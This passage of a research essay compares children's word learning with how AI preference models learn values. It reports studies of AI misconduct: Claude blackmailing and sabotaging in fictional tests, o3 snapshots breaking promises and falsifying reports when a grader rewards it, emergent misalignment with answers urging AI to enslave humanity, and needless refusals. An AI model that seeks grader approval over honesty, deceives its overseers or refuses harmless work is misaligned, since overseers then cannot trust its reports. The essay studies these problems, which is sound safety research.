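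Training examples can also include explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined similar opportunities reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3 percent.

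The better examples probably differed from the others in more than their reasons. The researchers produced them by instructing the assistant to oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. The assistant's answers may therefore have shown better values as well as more reasoning.

A third dataset is a stronger test of transfer because it contained conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. A much smaller amount of this data worked as well as the larger datasets that resembled the tests. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to better fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

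OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The company trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well and their reasons for doing so, and another copy on documents about AIs that behaved badly. It then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. The models still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but on average they behaved alike in agentic tests. On one test of concern for people's wellbeing, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

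These documents were not about a spec for the model itself, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the stories had no examples of the model's own good behaviour to explain. In the Anthropic experiments, the benefits of studying the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. Explanations seem to work best when the model also practises the choices they explain.

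### How a reason differs from a name

In the child studies, matching pairs without names did not produce a general shape bias, perhaps because names showed which objects belonged together. In *FSPO*, a record of who made each choice similarly groups one user's choices, so the model can look for what they have in common.

A stated reason can group choices made by different users about different subjects. An honest email to a client and an advert that mentions the damp look different, but "it didn't mislead anyone" can explain both choices. A reason is also more informative than a name. The infants learned from the name "wif" that two toys belonged together, but had to discover for themselves that the toys shared a shape. A model can learn from the reason "affordable" which dimension matters and which end of it to prefer.

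The experiments with explanations therefore show that models can use a dimension identified for them, which is easier than discovering it. A closer parallel to the child studies would attach the same meaningless label to choices that depended on the same consideration. The model would have to find that consideration, then use it to interpret a new user's choice. If this worked, developers could group choices without explaining every group correctly.

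### Stating a reason without choosing by it

A model that can name the right consideration may still not use it. Qiu and colleagues tested this by asking models to rate how much a user cared about each feature, then calculating which flight those ratings implied. Before training, Gemma's ratings implied the right flight 48 percent of the time, but it recommended the right flight only 37 percent of the time. The implied and recommended flights matched in only 46 percent of cases. People playing the assistant were no more consistent, as their ratings and recommendations matched in 42 percent of cases.

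The original Gemma model barely improved when the researchers put the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in the prompt. Its recommendations were then right 38 percent of the time.

Training Gemma only to report the Bayesian assistant's best estimate of a user's preferences also left a large gap. Its reports implied the right flight 79 percent of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55 percent of the time. Training on both the estimates and the recommendations brought both figures close to 80 percent. Qwen, trained on recommendations, had the reverse gap. It chose the right flight 68 percent of the time, but its reports of what the user cared about were little better than guessing (36 percent).

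A model's reports and choices can agree even if different information produces them. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for a causal connection inside the flight models. They first showed that they could read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. They then altered that activity to resemble what the model produces for, say, a user who strongly prefers low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should.

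The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses passed this test 77 percent of the time. The version trained on correct answers scored 52 percent, which is close to chance, even though its activity also contained estimates of the user's preferences. When the researchers entered those estimates into the Bayesian assistant's formula, agreement with the assistant rose from 69 to 78 percent, so the model had not been fully using its information about the user. For the version trained on Bayesian guesses, the same step raised agreement by only 2 percentage points, to 86 percent.

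The evidence on constitutions is more mixed. Kutasov and colleagues worried that Claude might memorize its constitution without adopting it. Experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

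The trading experiment gives the clearest evidence that what a model says can differ from what it chooses. In conversation, the charter-trained model that followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the one that followed it 13 percent of the time knew the clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Baines and colleagues saw a similar split when they used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. A model trained to reason before choosing would often discuss the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then pick the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Asking the models about the charter would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when the charter and profit favoured different crews.

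## When the model learns a stand-in for the value

Some models in the trading experiment still chose crews by price after reading a charter that stated the rules. A preference model usually has no such document and must learn the value from people's choices, where something easier to detect may accompany the value nearly every time. The model can then learn a strong bias toward this stand-in, carry it over to new subjects and still predict most choices correctly.

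### Shape as a stand-in for function

By adult standards, children's shape bias relies on a stand-in, because adults name most manufactured things by what their makers designed them to do. A grandfather clock and a digital travel alarm look nothing alike, but both are clocks because both tell the time. *A Mutually Facilitative Relationship Between Learning Names and Learning Concepts* (Kemler Nelson, O'Neil and Asher, 2008) cites a 1989 experiment by Lance Rips in which adults heard about an object that looked like an umbrella but was designed as a lampshade, and they classified it as a lampshade.

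Young children more often go by shape, and in many early experiments that set shape against function, they ignored function. A child can see an object's shape at a glance, but has to watch someone use the object, or hear about it, to learn what it is for. Objects with the same shape also usually have the same function, as spoons do. Rabbit-shaped slippers are a rare exception. They belong with toy rabbits by shape and with shoes by function, but a child may see hundreds of ordinary objects before anything like them.

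Kemler Nelson and colleagues think the early experiments exaggerated children's reliance on shape, because the invented objects often had functions that didn't explain why they were built that way. When the function does explain the structure, four-year-olds extend an object's name to others with the same function, even when different objects look more like the original. On this view, children use shape as a clue to function and fall back on it when they don't know the function.

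Their own experiment suggests that knowing what an object is for also helps children remember its name. Thirty-two four-year-olds heard invented names for four unfamiliar objects, including a cherry pitter and a strap wrench. Half of the children learned what each object was for. The others heard irrelevant facts, such as who had given the object to the experimenter, and fitted each object onto its outline on a board. Children who learned the functions later recalled an average of 1.44 of the four names, compared with 0.69 for the others. Both groups did about equally well at pointing to an object when they heard its name. Six of the 16 children who hadn't learned the functions asked or guessed what the objects were for.

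So children who start with shape can move to function once they can see it. That move may be harder with values. Harm, consent and honesty are like function because they are seldom visible on the surface of a text. An email that blames a supplier reads the same whether or not the supplier was late, and a message with someone's photograph attached doesn't show whether that person agreed to its use. Length, tone and agreement with the user are like shape because anyone can see them in the text.

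The comparison also makes the models' situation look better than it is. A spoon needs a certain shape to hold soup, so its shape stays tied to its use, but nothing similar ties honesty to brevity. Training a model to score well can also weaken the link between a value and its stand-in, as it did when the feeding robot learned to carry the spoon past the person's mouth.

### When honest drafts are always the shorter ones

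As with the first email choice, comparisons can't show whether users want honesty or brevity if the honest draft is always the shorter one. For example, the hypothesis that users want honesty and the hypothesis that they want short emails could both predict that users will pick the short, honest draft 90 percent of the time.

If the model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of brevity, perhaps because length is easier to detect, the odds stay at 4 to 1 after any number of comparisons.

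Now the user sees a pair in which the honest draft is long and the misleading one is short. The probability that the user picks the honest draft is 0.9 under the honesty account and 0.1 under the brevity account. If the user does pick it, the odds move to 9 to 4 in favour of honesty. A second choice like it moves them to 81 to 4, which is a probability of about 95 percent for the honesty account.

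Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but when they nearly are, telling their effects apart takes much more data. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ²). If the honest draft is the shorter one in 90 percent of pairs, ρ is 0.8, and the developer needs 2.8 times as many comparisons as if honesty and length were unrelated. At 99 percent the factor is 25, and at 99.9 percent it is 250.

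Annotators judging the separating pairs must also be able to tell which draft is honest. Suppose they don't know who caused the delay, and in ten pairs they spot the false excuse and choose the honest draft three times, but choose the shorter draft the other seven. Those choices favour the brevity account by 9⁴, or about 6,600 to 1. The data meant to correct the model would reinforce the stand-in, even if every annotator would have picked the honest draft had they known the facts.

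A prior toward honesty could lead the model to favour honesty over the stand-in, even without pairs that separate the two. But an overhypothesis learned from earlier choices inherits any coincidence that runs through all of them, and more categories of the same sort would only make the model more confident in the stand-in. Many varied categories help when the coincidence doesn't hold in some of them, as it might well not in adverts, where admitting to the damp takes extra words.

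A stand-in can also come from people's reasoning. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. The user with the missed deadline may choose short emails only because they think clients skip long ones. A model that learns to value brevity for its own sake will keep shortening emails even when the client has asked for a full account.

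### What human feedback contains

A developer who suspects that length is the stand-in can test for it, but the stand-in may be something nobody thought of. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find the features in a preference dataset without listing them in advance. Their method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. The result records how the two answers differ, but people can't read it. So they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features at a time. It learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.

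A language model then describes what distinguishes the answers in five pairs where a feature is strong, for example that one "uses emojis". Another model applies this description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the feature's values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

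On average, predictions from these features improve on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained preference model does. In one dataset that includes annotators' written reasons for their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the reason 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features picked at random. These results don't prove that a feature caused anyone's choice, but as Movva and colleagues note, a preference model can learn a feature that merely predicts choices.

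Across the seven datasets, annotators consistently favoured direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points, a larger effect than the 36-point gain from being direct and on topic. Framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism raised it by 12 points. A preference model trained on such data can improve its accuracy by rewarding formatting and optimism. Consistent with this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that preference models rely excessively on length, style and formatting.

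Some of the features seem to reflect a sensible judgement about something else. Annotators for HH-RLHF marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, by 14 points. They presumably wanted the model to help wherever it could, but a model could learn from their ratings never to admit doubt. Earlier research found that training on this dataset does increase overconfidence.

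In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request, so the annotators were apparently penalizing irrelevance. A model trained on their choices might instead learn to penalize talk of sustainability, even when a user asks about solar panels.

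The preferences in these datasets also conflict on traits other than informality and refusals. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them. Developers often train on several datasets at once, which may cancel out a stand-in such as joking or, just as easily, something people care about.

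How developers generate the answers affects which features can vary separately. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, which differed more in content. A developer who wants honesty and length to vary separately can therefore check the answers for this before paying people to compare them.

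### Correcting harmful preferences

On LMArena, the dislike of refusals had the largest effect of any feature, and the refused requests were typically toxic where that dislike was strongest. Three of the top five features were potentially unsafe. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost 14 points, and this held even after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

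As a remedy, Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained preference models on the original and the altered data and compared them on RewardBench 2, a standard test for such models. The model trained on the original data answered 8.9 percent of the safety questions correctly, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. With 1,000 reversals, safety accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, and scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not measurably fall.

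That is a large improvement for so few changes, although the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The remedy also requires someone to recognize that a feature is harmful and decide what the choices should have been. Many LMArena visitors probably wanted an answer to their toxic request, so the researchers were overruling a real preference, not removing a stand-in. Few people would object to that, but reversing people's choices about jokes or optimism would be harder to defend.

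### Traits that hitchhike on a good reward

Even a flawless score can leave a stand-in in the model that writes the answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. In a simple form, the change in a trait's average level over one round is

ΔT = Cov(w, T) / w̄,

where T is the level of the trait, w is the factor by which selection multiplies each variant's frequency, and w̄ is the average of w.

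Suppose half of a model's email drafts are honest and half are misleading. If 80 percent of the honest drafts and 20 percent of the misleading ones are short, then half of all drafts are short. The reward depends only on honesty, and one round of training multiplies the frequency of honest drafts by 1.2 and of misleading drafts by 0.8. Honest drafts now make up 60 percent, so the share of short drafts rises from 50 percent to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 percent, even though length did not affect the reward. The equation gives the same increase of six points.

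The paper's simulation works similarly. The reward depends on an action's hidden quality, and the researchers vary how strongly a trait correlates with that quality while keeping the reward function the same. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and rarer when it is negative.

### The grader's approval

Adding long honest answers and short misleading ones can weaken a bias toward length. This kind of remedy cannot teach a model to favour honesty over the grader's approval. The grader is whatever scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, such as a preference model, another language model or a set of software tests. A developer would need an example in which an honest answer earned the reward without the grader's approval, but no such example can exist because the grader's approval produces the reward. Approval and honesty differ only when the grader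 makes a mistake, and then the reward goes to the answer it approved.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, such a model behaves the same as one that does what they intend. Occasionally a model's answer reveals that it is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a model that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. But prompts like this are an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognize the trap.

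The researchers therefore changed what models believed through training. One copy of a model trained on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of Python code, *f*, and users preferred the opposite style. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

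grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* − rate of *f* when users want *f*.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The test needs the opposing preference because, in trials with documents about only one party, models sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style in those trials might have been trying to please users.

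Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other three grew during training, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

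They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
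|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who saw only the condition in which the grader rewards honesty would have judged the late snapshot more honest. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. The exact percentages call for some caution because the documents made honesty more prominent in general and probably lowered the rate of broken promises in both conditions.

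The method also gave mostly correct answers for models with a known motive. The researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually favoured the party each model was trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained a model to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

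It is less clear how general the effect is. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The two models' training may differ in ways that matter, so both results could be right. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that would fit training equally well, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise.

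### What variety favours

The toddlers formed a general shape bias because their training categories had shape in common and little else. Variety helped by eliminating every other coincidental similarity. The grader's approval is also common to every training task, so variety may strengthen a model's tendency to pursue it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, predicts that spreading the same amount of computing over more varied tasks will make training favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. The paper introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

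A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, and a strategy's weight grows by 10% in each round where it earns reward. A general strategy earns reward in every round but starts with only a ten-thousandth of the weight of a trick that works on one kind of task. If there is only one kind of task, both grow equally and the general strategy stays negligible. With two kinds, each with its own trick, each trick grows in only 100 rounds, and the general strategy ends with 1.4 times the weight of either trick. With ten kinds, it ends with about 2,800 times the weight of any one trick.

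*Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis and illustrates it with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

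Variety would help honesty just as much if honesty earned reward in every task. So variety still helps to teach a bias toward a value, by weakening stand-ins that work in only one subject, such as brevity in emails. But it can't separate honesty from seeking the grader's approval when both always earn the reward, and the grader's mistakes give approval-seeking an advantage. If the grader rewards a misleading answer in 1 percent of rounds, it makes about 2 such mistakes in 200 rounds, and approval-seeking gains on honesty by a factor of only 1.1², or about 1.2. Over 2,000 rounds, the factor is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

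More accurate graders would slow this drift, and a strong prior toward honesty would delay its effects. Developers could also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't go against their instructions. Redwood Research suggests that this could let well-aligned motives earn nearly as much reward as any others, but Højmark and colleagues note that the model can still generalize in undesirable ways.

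They also warn that training a model directly against bad behaviour may change only what it believes the grader rewards. A developer trying to teach a bias toward honesty could use the grader gap as a test to compare training methods, but if the model were trained to pass it, passing would become another behaviour the grader rewards.

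## When a learned bias is applied where it does not hold

A model can learn the right dimension and still overgeneralize, applying the lesson to a case unlike those it learned from. For example, a model that has learned from references and apologies that length rarely matters might write a 400-word warning about a gas leak. Unlike a learned stand-in, this bias is sound in most cases, so more ordinary examples will only strengthen it.

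### Naming a sponge by its shape

Shape is a good guide to the names of hammers and keys, but soft things like towels and blankets differ mainly in what they are made of. Samuelson and Smith (2000), in *Children's attention to rigid and deformable shape in naming and non-naming tasks*, found that three-year-olds expected soft objects of the same material to share properties, but still applied a soft object's name to other things of the same shape.

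Samuelson, Horst and colleagues (2008), in *Rigid thinking about deformables*, then compared 16 children at each of three ages. An experimenter named an object, such as a V-shaped piece of yellow sponge, and often demonstrated a property of its material, for example by squishing the sponge into a cup. The child said yes or no to six other objects, two matching the first in shape, two in colour and two in material.

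Three-year-olds accepted the shape matches most often, even for soft objects. Two-year-olds accepted shape and material matches about equally often for soft objects, and so did four-year-olds who had seen a demonstration about the material. At every age, children favoured shape for rigid objects. In a second experiment, 24 three-year-olds heard "some kiv", the way English speakers refer to substances, instead of "a kiv". They still favoured shape, so the wording of the question had not caused their preference.

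Samuelson and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds apply what they have learned about rigid things to soft ones. Most of the nouns these children know name rigid things that share a shape, and their few words for soft things, such as "napkin", follow the same grammar. Two-year-olds have not yet learned this pattern as firmly, and four-year-olds know enough words to have noticed exceptions. The same learning would explain both the correct guesses about spoons and the mistakes about sponges.

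The evidence for this rise and fall comes from only two soft objects, and the researchers did not measure the children's vocabularies. They also excluded more two-year-olds than they kept, although a looser standard for inclusion gave the same pattern. Abdelrahim and Frank's pooled data show no such rise and fall for the shape bias in general.

Evidence can also outweigh the bias. Truxaw, Krasnow and colleagues (2006) found in *Conditions Under Which Function Information Attenuates Name Extension via Shape* that children stop relying on shape when they learn an object's function, whether or not the information concerns the maker's intent. According to *It's taking shape*, three-year-olds also rely less on shape when objects share two other features.

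### When the test forces an answer

Some apparent overgeneralization comes from the design of the test. Cimpian and Markman (2005), in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, taught children aged three to five names for familiar things in "frog language" and asked them to find another. Each child had to choose between an object of the same shape but a different kind and one of the same broad kind but a different shape. In earlier studies of this type, the choices for a carrot were a nail and a potato.

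When the pictures showed simple objects on their own, children picked the shape match 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. With more complex objects, or objects in a natural setting, they did no better than guessing. Another 24 children could also choose a blank card to say that neither picture was right. They picked the shape match 25 to 39 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, even for the simple objects. Cimpian and Markman conclude that children had been picking the shape match because they had to pick something.

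This result doesn't explain the mistakes about soft objects, because the children tested on those objects could reject every option, and the three-year-olds still accepted the shape matches. It also comes from comparing shape with category, whereas the usual test compares shape with colour and texture.

Comparisons for training preference models often force a choice. A user who finds two drafts equally good may pick the shorter one just to give an answer, and the model will treat that choice as evidence that the user prefers shorter drafts. Letting users report a tie would avoid this.

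### Dimensions that adults have learned to ignore

Adults are slow to use a dimension that earlier experience taught them to ignore. In the classic experiments, people learn to sort pictures by one dimension, such as shape, while colour varies but doesn't matter. When the rule changes, people usually learn a new rule about shape faster than one about colour. This could be because they have learned to ignore colour, or because they can't stop attending to shape.

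Experiments by the psychologist John Kruschke and his colleagues help distinguish between these explanations. Participants first learn that one symptom reliably indicates an invented disease. Later patients with that disease also have a second symptom, which adds no information. When the second symptom then becomes useful for diagnosing something else, participants learn this more slowly than for a comparable symptom they had no reason to ignore. So some of the difficulty comes from having learned that a cue is useless.

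### What it costs to ignore length

The Bayesian model of choices can put a number on this cost. In that model, τ² is how much a dimension's weight varies between situations, and σ² is the variance of the noise in people's choices. Suppose someone makes *n* choices between messages that differ by one unit in length and in nothing else. On average, the learner recovers this share of the person's true weight on length:

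nτ² / (nτ² + σ²).

It reaches half when *n* = σ²/τ². If σ² is 1, a learner with no earlier experience (τ² = 1) needs one choice to get there, but a learner that has learned that length hardly ever matters (τ² = 0.01) needs 100.

| Choices that isolate length | Share recovered, τ² = 1 | Share recovered, τ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 900 | 99.9% | 90% |

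Suppose a building manager asks an assistant to warn residents about a gas leak. A long warning scores 0.25 units higher on honesty because it is more candid about the cause, while a short one scores one unit higher on shortness. In an emergency, the residents give honesty and shortness a weight of 2 each, so they prefer the short warning by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The assistant already knows their weight on honesty, so it will write the short warning only when its estimated weight on shortness exceeds 0.5. Reaching that estimate takes one choice between a pair of warnings if τ² is 1, but if τ² is 0.01 it takes 34 choices, more than residents will make during a gas leak.

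The bias may still improve accuracy on average. Suppose length has a weight of 2 in some situations and 0 in the rest, and each learner sees one choice per situation. The learner with the smaller variance has the lower average squared error if length matters in fewer than about 9 percent of situations. In that case, a developer who looked only at average accuracy would prefer this learner, even though it fails in the emergency.

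### How a bias about values could misfire

A model may miss a value that is new or rare. Suppose a user rejects an advert that exaggerates what a product does and also imitates a singer's voice without her permission. If honesty has a variance of 4 from earlier learning and consent has a variance of 1, the model estimates from this choice a weight of 0.67 for honesty and only 0.17 for consent. As with the second symptom, it attributes most of the rejection to the familiar explanation. If consent had often varied in earlier choices without affecting them, and its variance had shrunk to 0.01, its estimated weight would be 0.002.

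A model may also impose the majority's priorities on people with different ones. Someone who learned in Boston that objects of the same shape share a name would wrongly predict about two-thirds of the Tsimane' children's choices. Similarly, an assistant trained mainly on people who value candour might keep suggesting blunt feedback to a user who cares more about not embarrassing a colleague. The user could correct this only by making many choices that go against the bias. Cai and colleagues gave hard-to-predict users more weight in training, but this helped only slightly.

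The opposite mistake is to overestimate the moral stakes of a choice. Suppose a user picks the shorter of two cake recipes, and the longer one also contains a little boasting, so it scores 0.2 units lower on honesty. With variances of 4 for honesty and 0.01 for shortness, the model estimates a weight of 0.68 on honesty and less than 0.01 on shortness. A model with equal variances would give shortness five times as much weight as honesty.

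Needless refusals could arise in a similar way, for example if an assistant won't explain how to kill a frozen program because requests about killing are usually harmful. Safety tests can overlook this problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers eight kinds of bad behaviour. For four of them, including dangerous content, a refusal counts as good behaviour, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on those four. The benchmark therefore reports refusals separately. To count needless refusals, a developer would also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

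Training a model to refuse less has its own risks. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to avoid excessive refusals and ends up with one that deceives its users. They base this scenario on evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task.

### Narrow training with broad effects

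In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote such code more than 80 percent of the time. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), it also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

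The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions picked because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on 12 open models, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. The effect usually appeared after the model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping training early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

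The misalignment seems to spread more to prompts that are similar to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close the original model's internal representation of each test prompt was to its representations of the training data. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training (average correlation between distance and harmfulness −0.73, over 12 combinations of model and dataset). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted the scores after narrow training from a model's activity before it. Samuelson and colleagues similarly expect children to stop naming objects by shape at some point as the objects become less like the rigid things they know.

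Superficial features also affect how far misalignment spreads. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Domingues and colleagues found, using eight models and 13 datasets, that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. They consider it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects.

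Emergent misalignment resembles overgeneralization because training in one area changes behaviour in others. But children who name a sponge by its shape are misapplying a sound lesson, whereas these models were trained to do something bad. Emergent misalignment also differs from a bias about which dimensions carry values, because a model with that bias still learns from a person's choices which direction they prefer. The fine-tuned models became more harmful regardless of who was asking, which is closer to first-order generalization.

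The broad effect may be a reasonable inference from the data. *Emergent Misalignment*, the earlier report of the experiments, found no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was still insecure, but the assistant was no longer hiding anything from the user. This suggests that the models learned from the apparent intent behind the code, since someone who secretly puts flaws in a client's software might well give dangerous advice too.

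These studies show that narrow training can influence behaviour on other subjects, which is encouraging for a bias toward honesty. The effect of format, though, suggests that honesty learned from emails may carry over to advice but not to a software agent's test reports.

### Separate biases for separate situations and people

Children can learn one rule for objects with eyes and another for objects without, and Kemp and colleagues' model of kinds shows how a learner could discover such a division. A preference model could likewise learn a large variance for length in emergency messages and a small one in references. But it would still have to recognize an emergency, and if the manager's request looked like a routine notice, it would apply the wrong bias with full confidence.

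A learned bias can fail to hold for some groups of people, as well as in some situations. Suppose 70 percent of users give honesty a weight of 0.8 and courtesy 0.2, while the rest give them 0.3 and 0.7. The average weights are 0.65 and 0.35. If one draft is a unit more honest and a unit less courteous than another, a model using the averages scores it 0.3 higher, although 30 percent of users would score it 0.4 lower.

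In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) describe a way to learn how much weight different groups of people give to each value. People compare two courses of action overall and then on each value. The method learns one shared measure of each value, sorts people into groups, and gives each group its own weights and policy. To avoid creating needless groups, it compares how badly the groups' weights fit their members with how much the groups differ from one another.

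This would protect the 30 percent, provided the model could tell which group a new user belonged to. But the method assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. That assumption would fail for two cultures that disagree about whether a polite excuse is dishonest. The developers also have to list the values in advance, so the method can't discover one they left out.

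### Letting the context change a feature's importance

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) observe in *Context Matters* that a person's preference may stay the same while the context changes which features matter. For example, someone who wants a kitchen robot to be safe cares how close it gets to a hot stove but not to a cold one.

Their method has two stages. The first learns a "calibrated" version of each feature, which takes the context into account. The person sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as keeping its distance from the stove. They can also say that the two are equivalent, as they would be if both stoves were off. The second stage uses ordinary comparisons to learn how much weight the person gives each calibrated feature. For the gas leak, a calibrated measure of shortness could be shortness multiplied by urgency. It would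 be zero in a routine reference and large in an emergency, even though the user's underlying preferences had not changed.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, and compared with methods that learn a shared representation from many tasks. When context affected only one feature, it needed a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15 percent more accurate with five to ten comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features. The simulated users also combined calibrated features exactly as the method assumes, which probably helped it.

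The learned features sometimes still mattered when they should not have, for example when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Random sampling had covered some situations poorly. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to reduce overgeneralization, though the researchers did not see it in a study with people, which used a few fixed contexts.

In that study, 12 people each answered 100 questions about each of two features. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the originals, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Six of the 12 broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, but the other six described five different variations. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and five had their own variations. A general bias about context would therefore have been a reasonable starting point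 for about half the group, and the rest would have needed to correct it.

### Keeping every dimension open

If a dimension's variance reaches zero, as it can in the method of Xiong and colleagues, no number of choices can restore it. A small positive variance avoids this, but needing 100 choices to recover is still slow.

A better prior can distinguish between two histories that have the same variance. In the first, length might have a weight of about 0.1, positive or negative, in every situation, which gives a variance of 0.01. In the second, it might have a weight of 2 in one situation out of 400 and zero in the rest, which also gives a variance of 4/400 = 0.01. For the second history, a learner could start with a 1 in 400 chance that length matters, with a weight variance of 4 if it does and a weight of zero if it doesn't.

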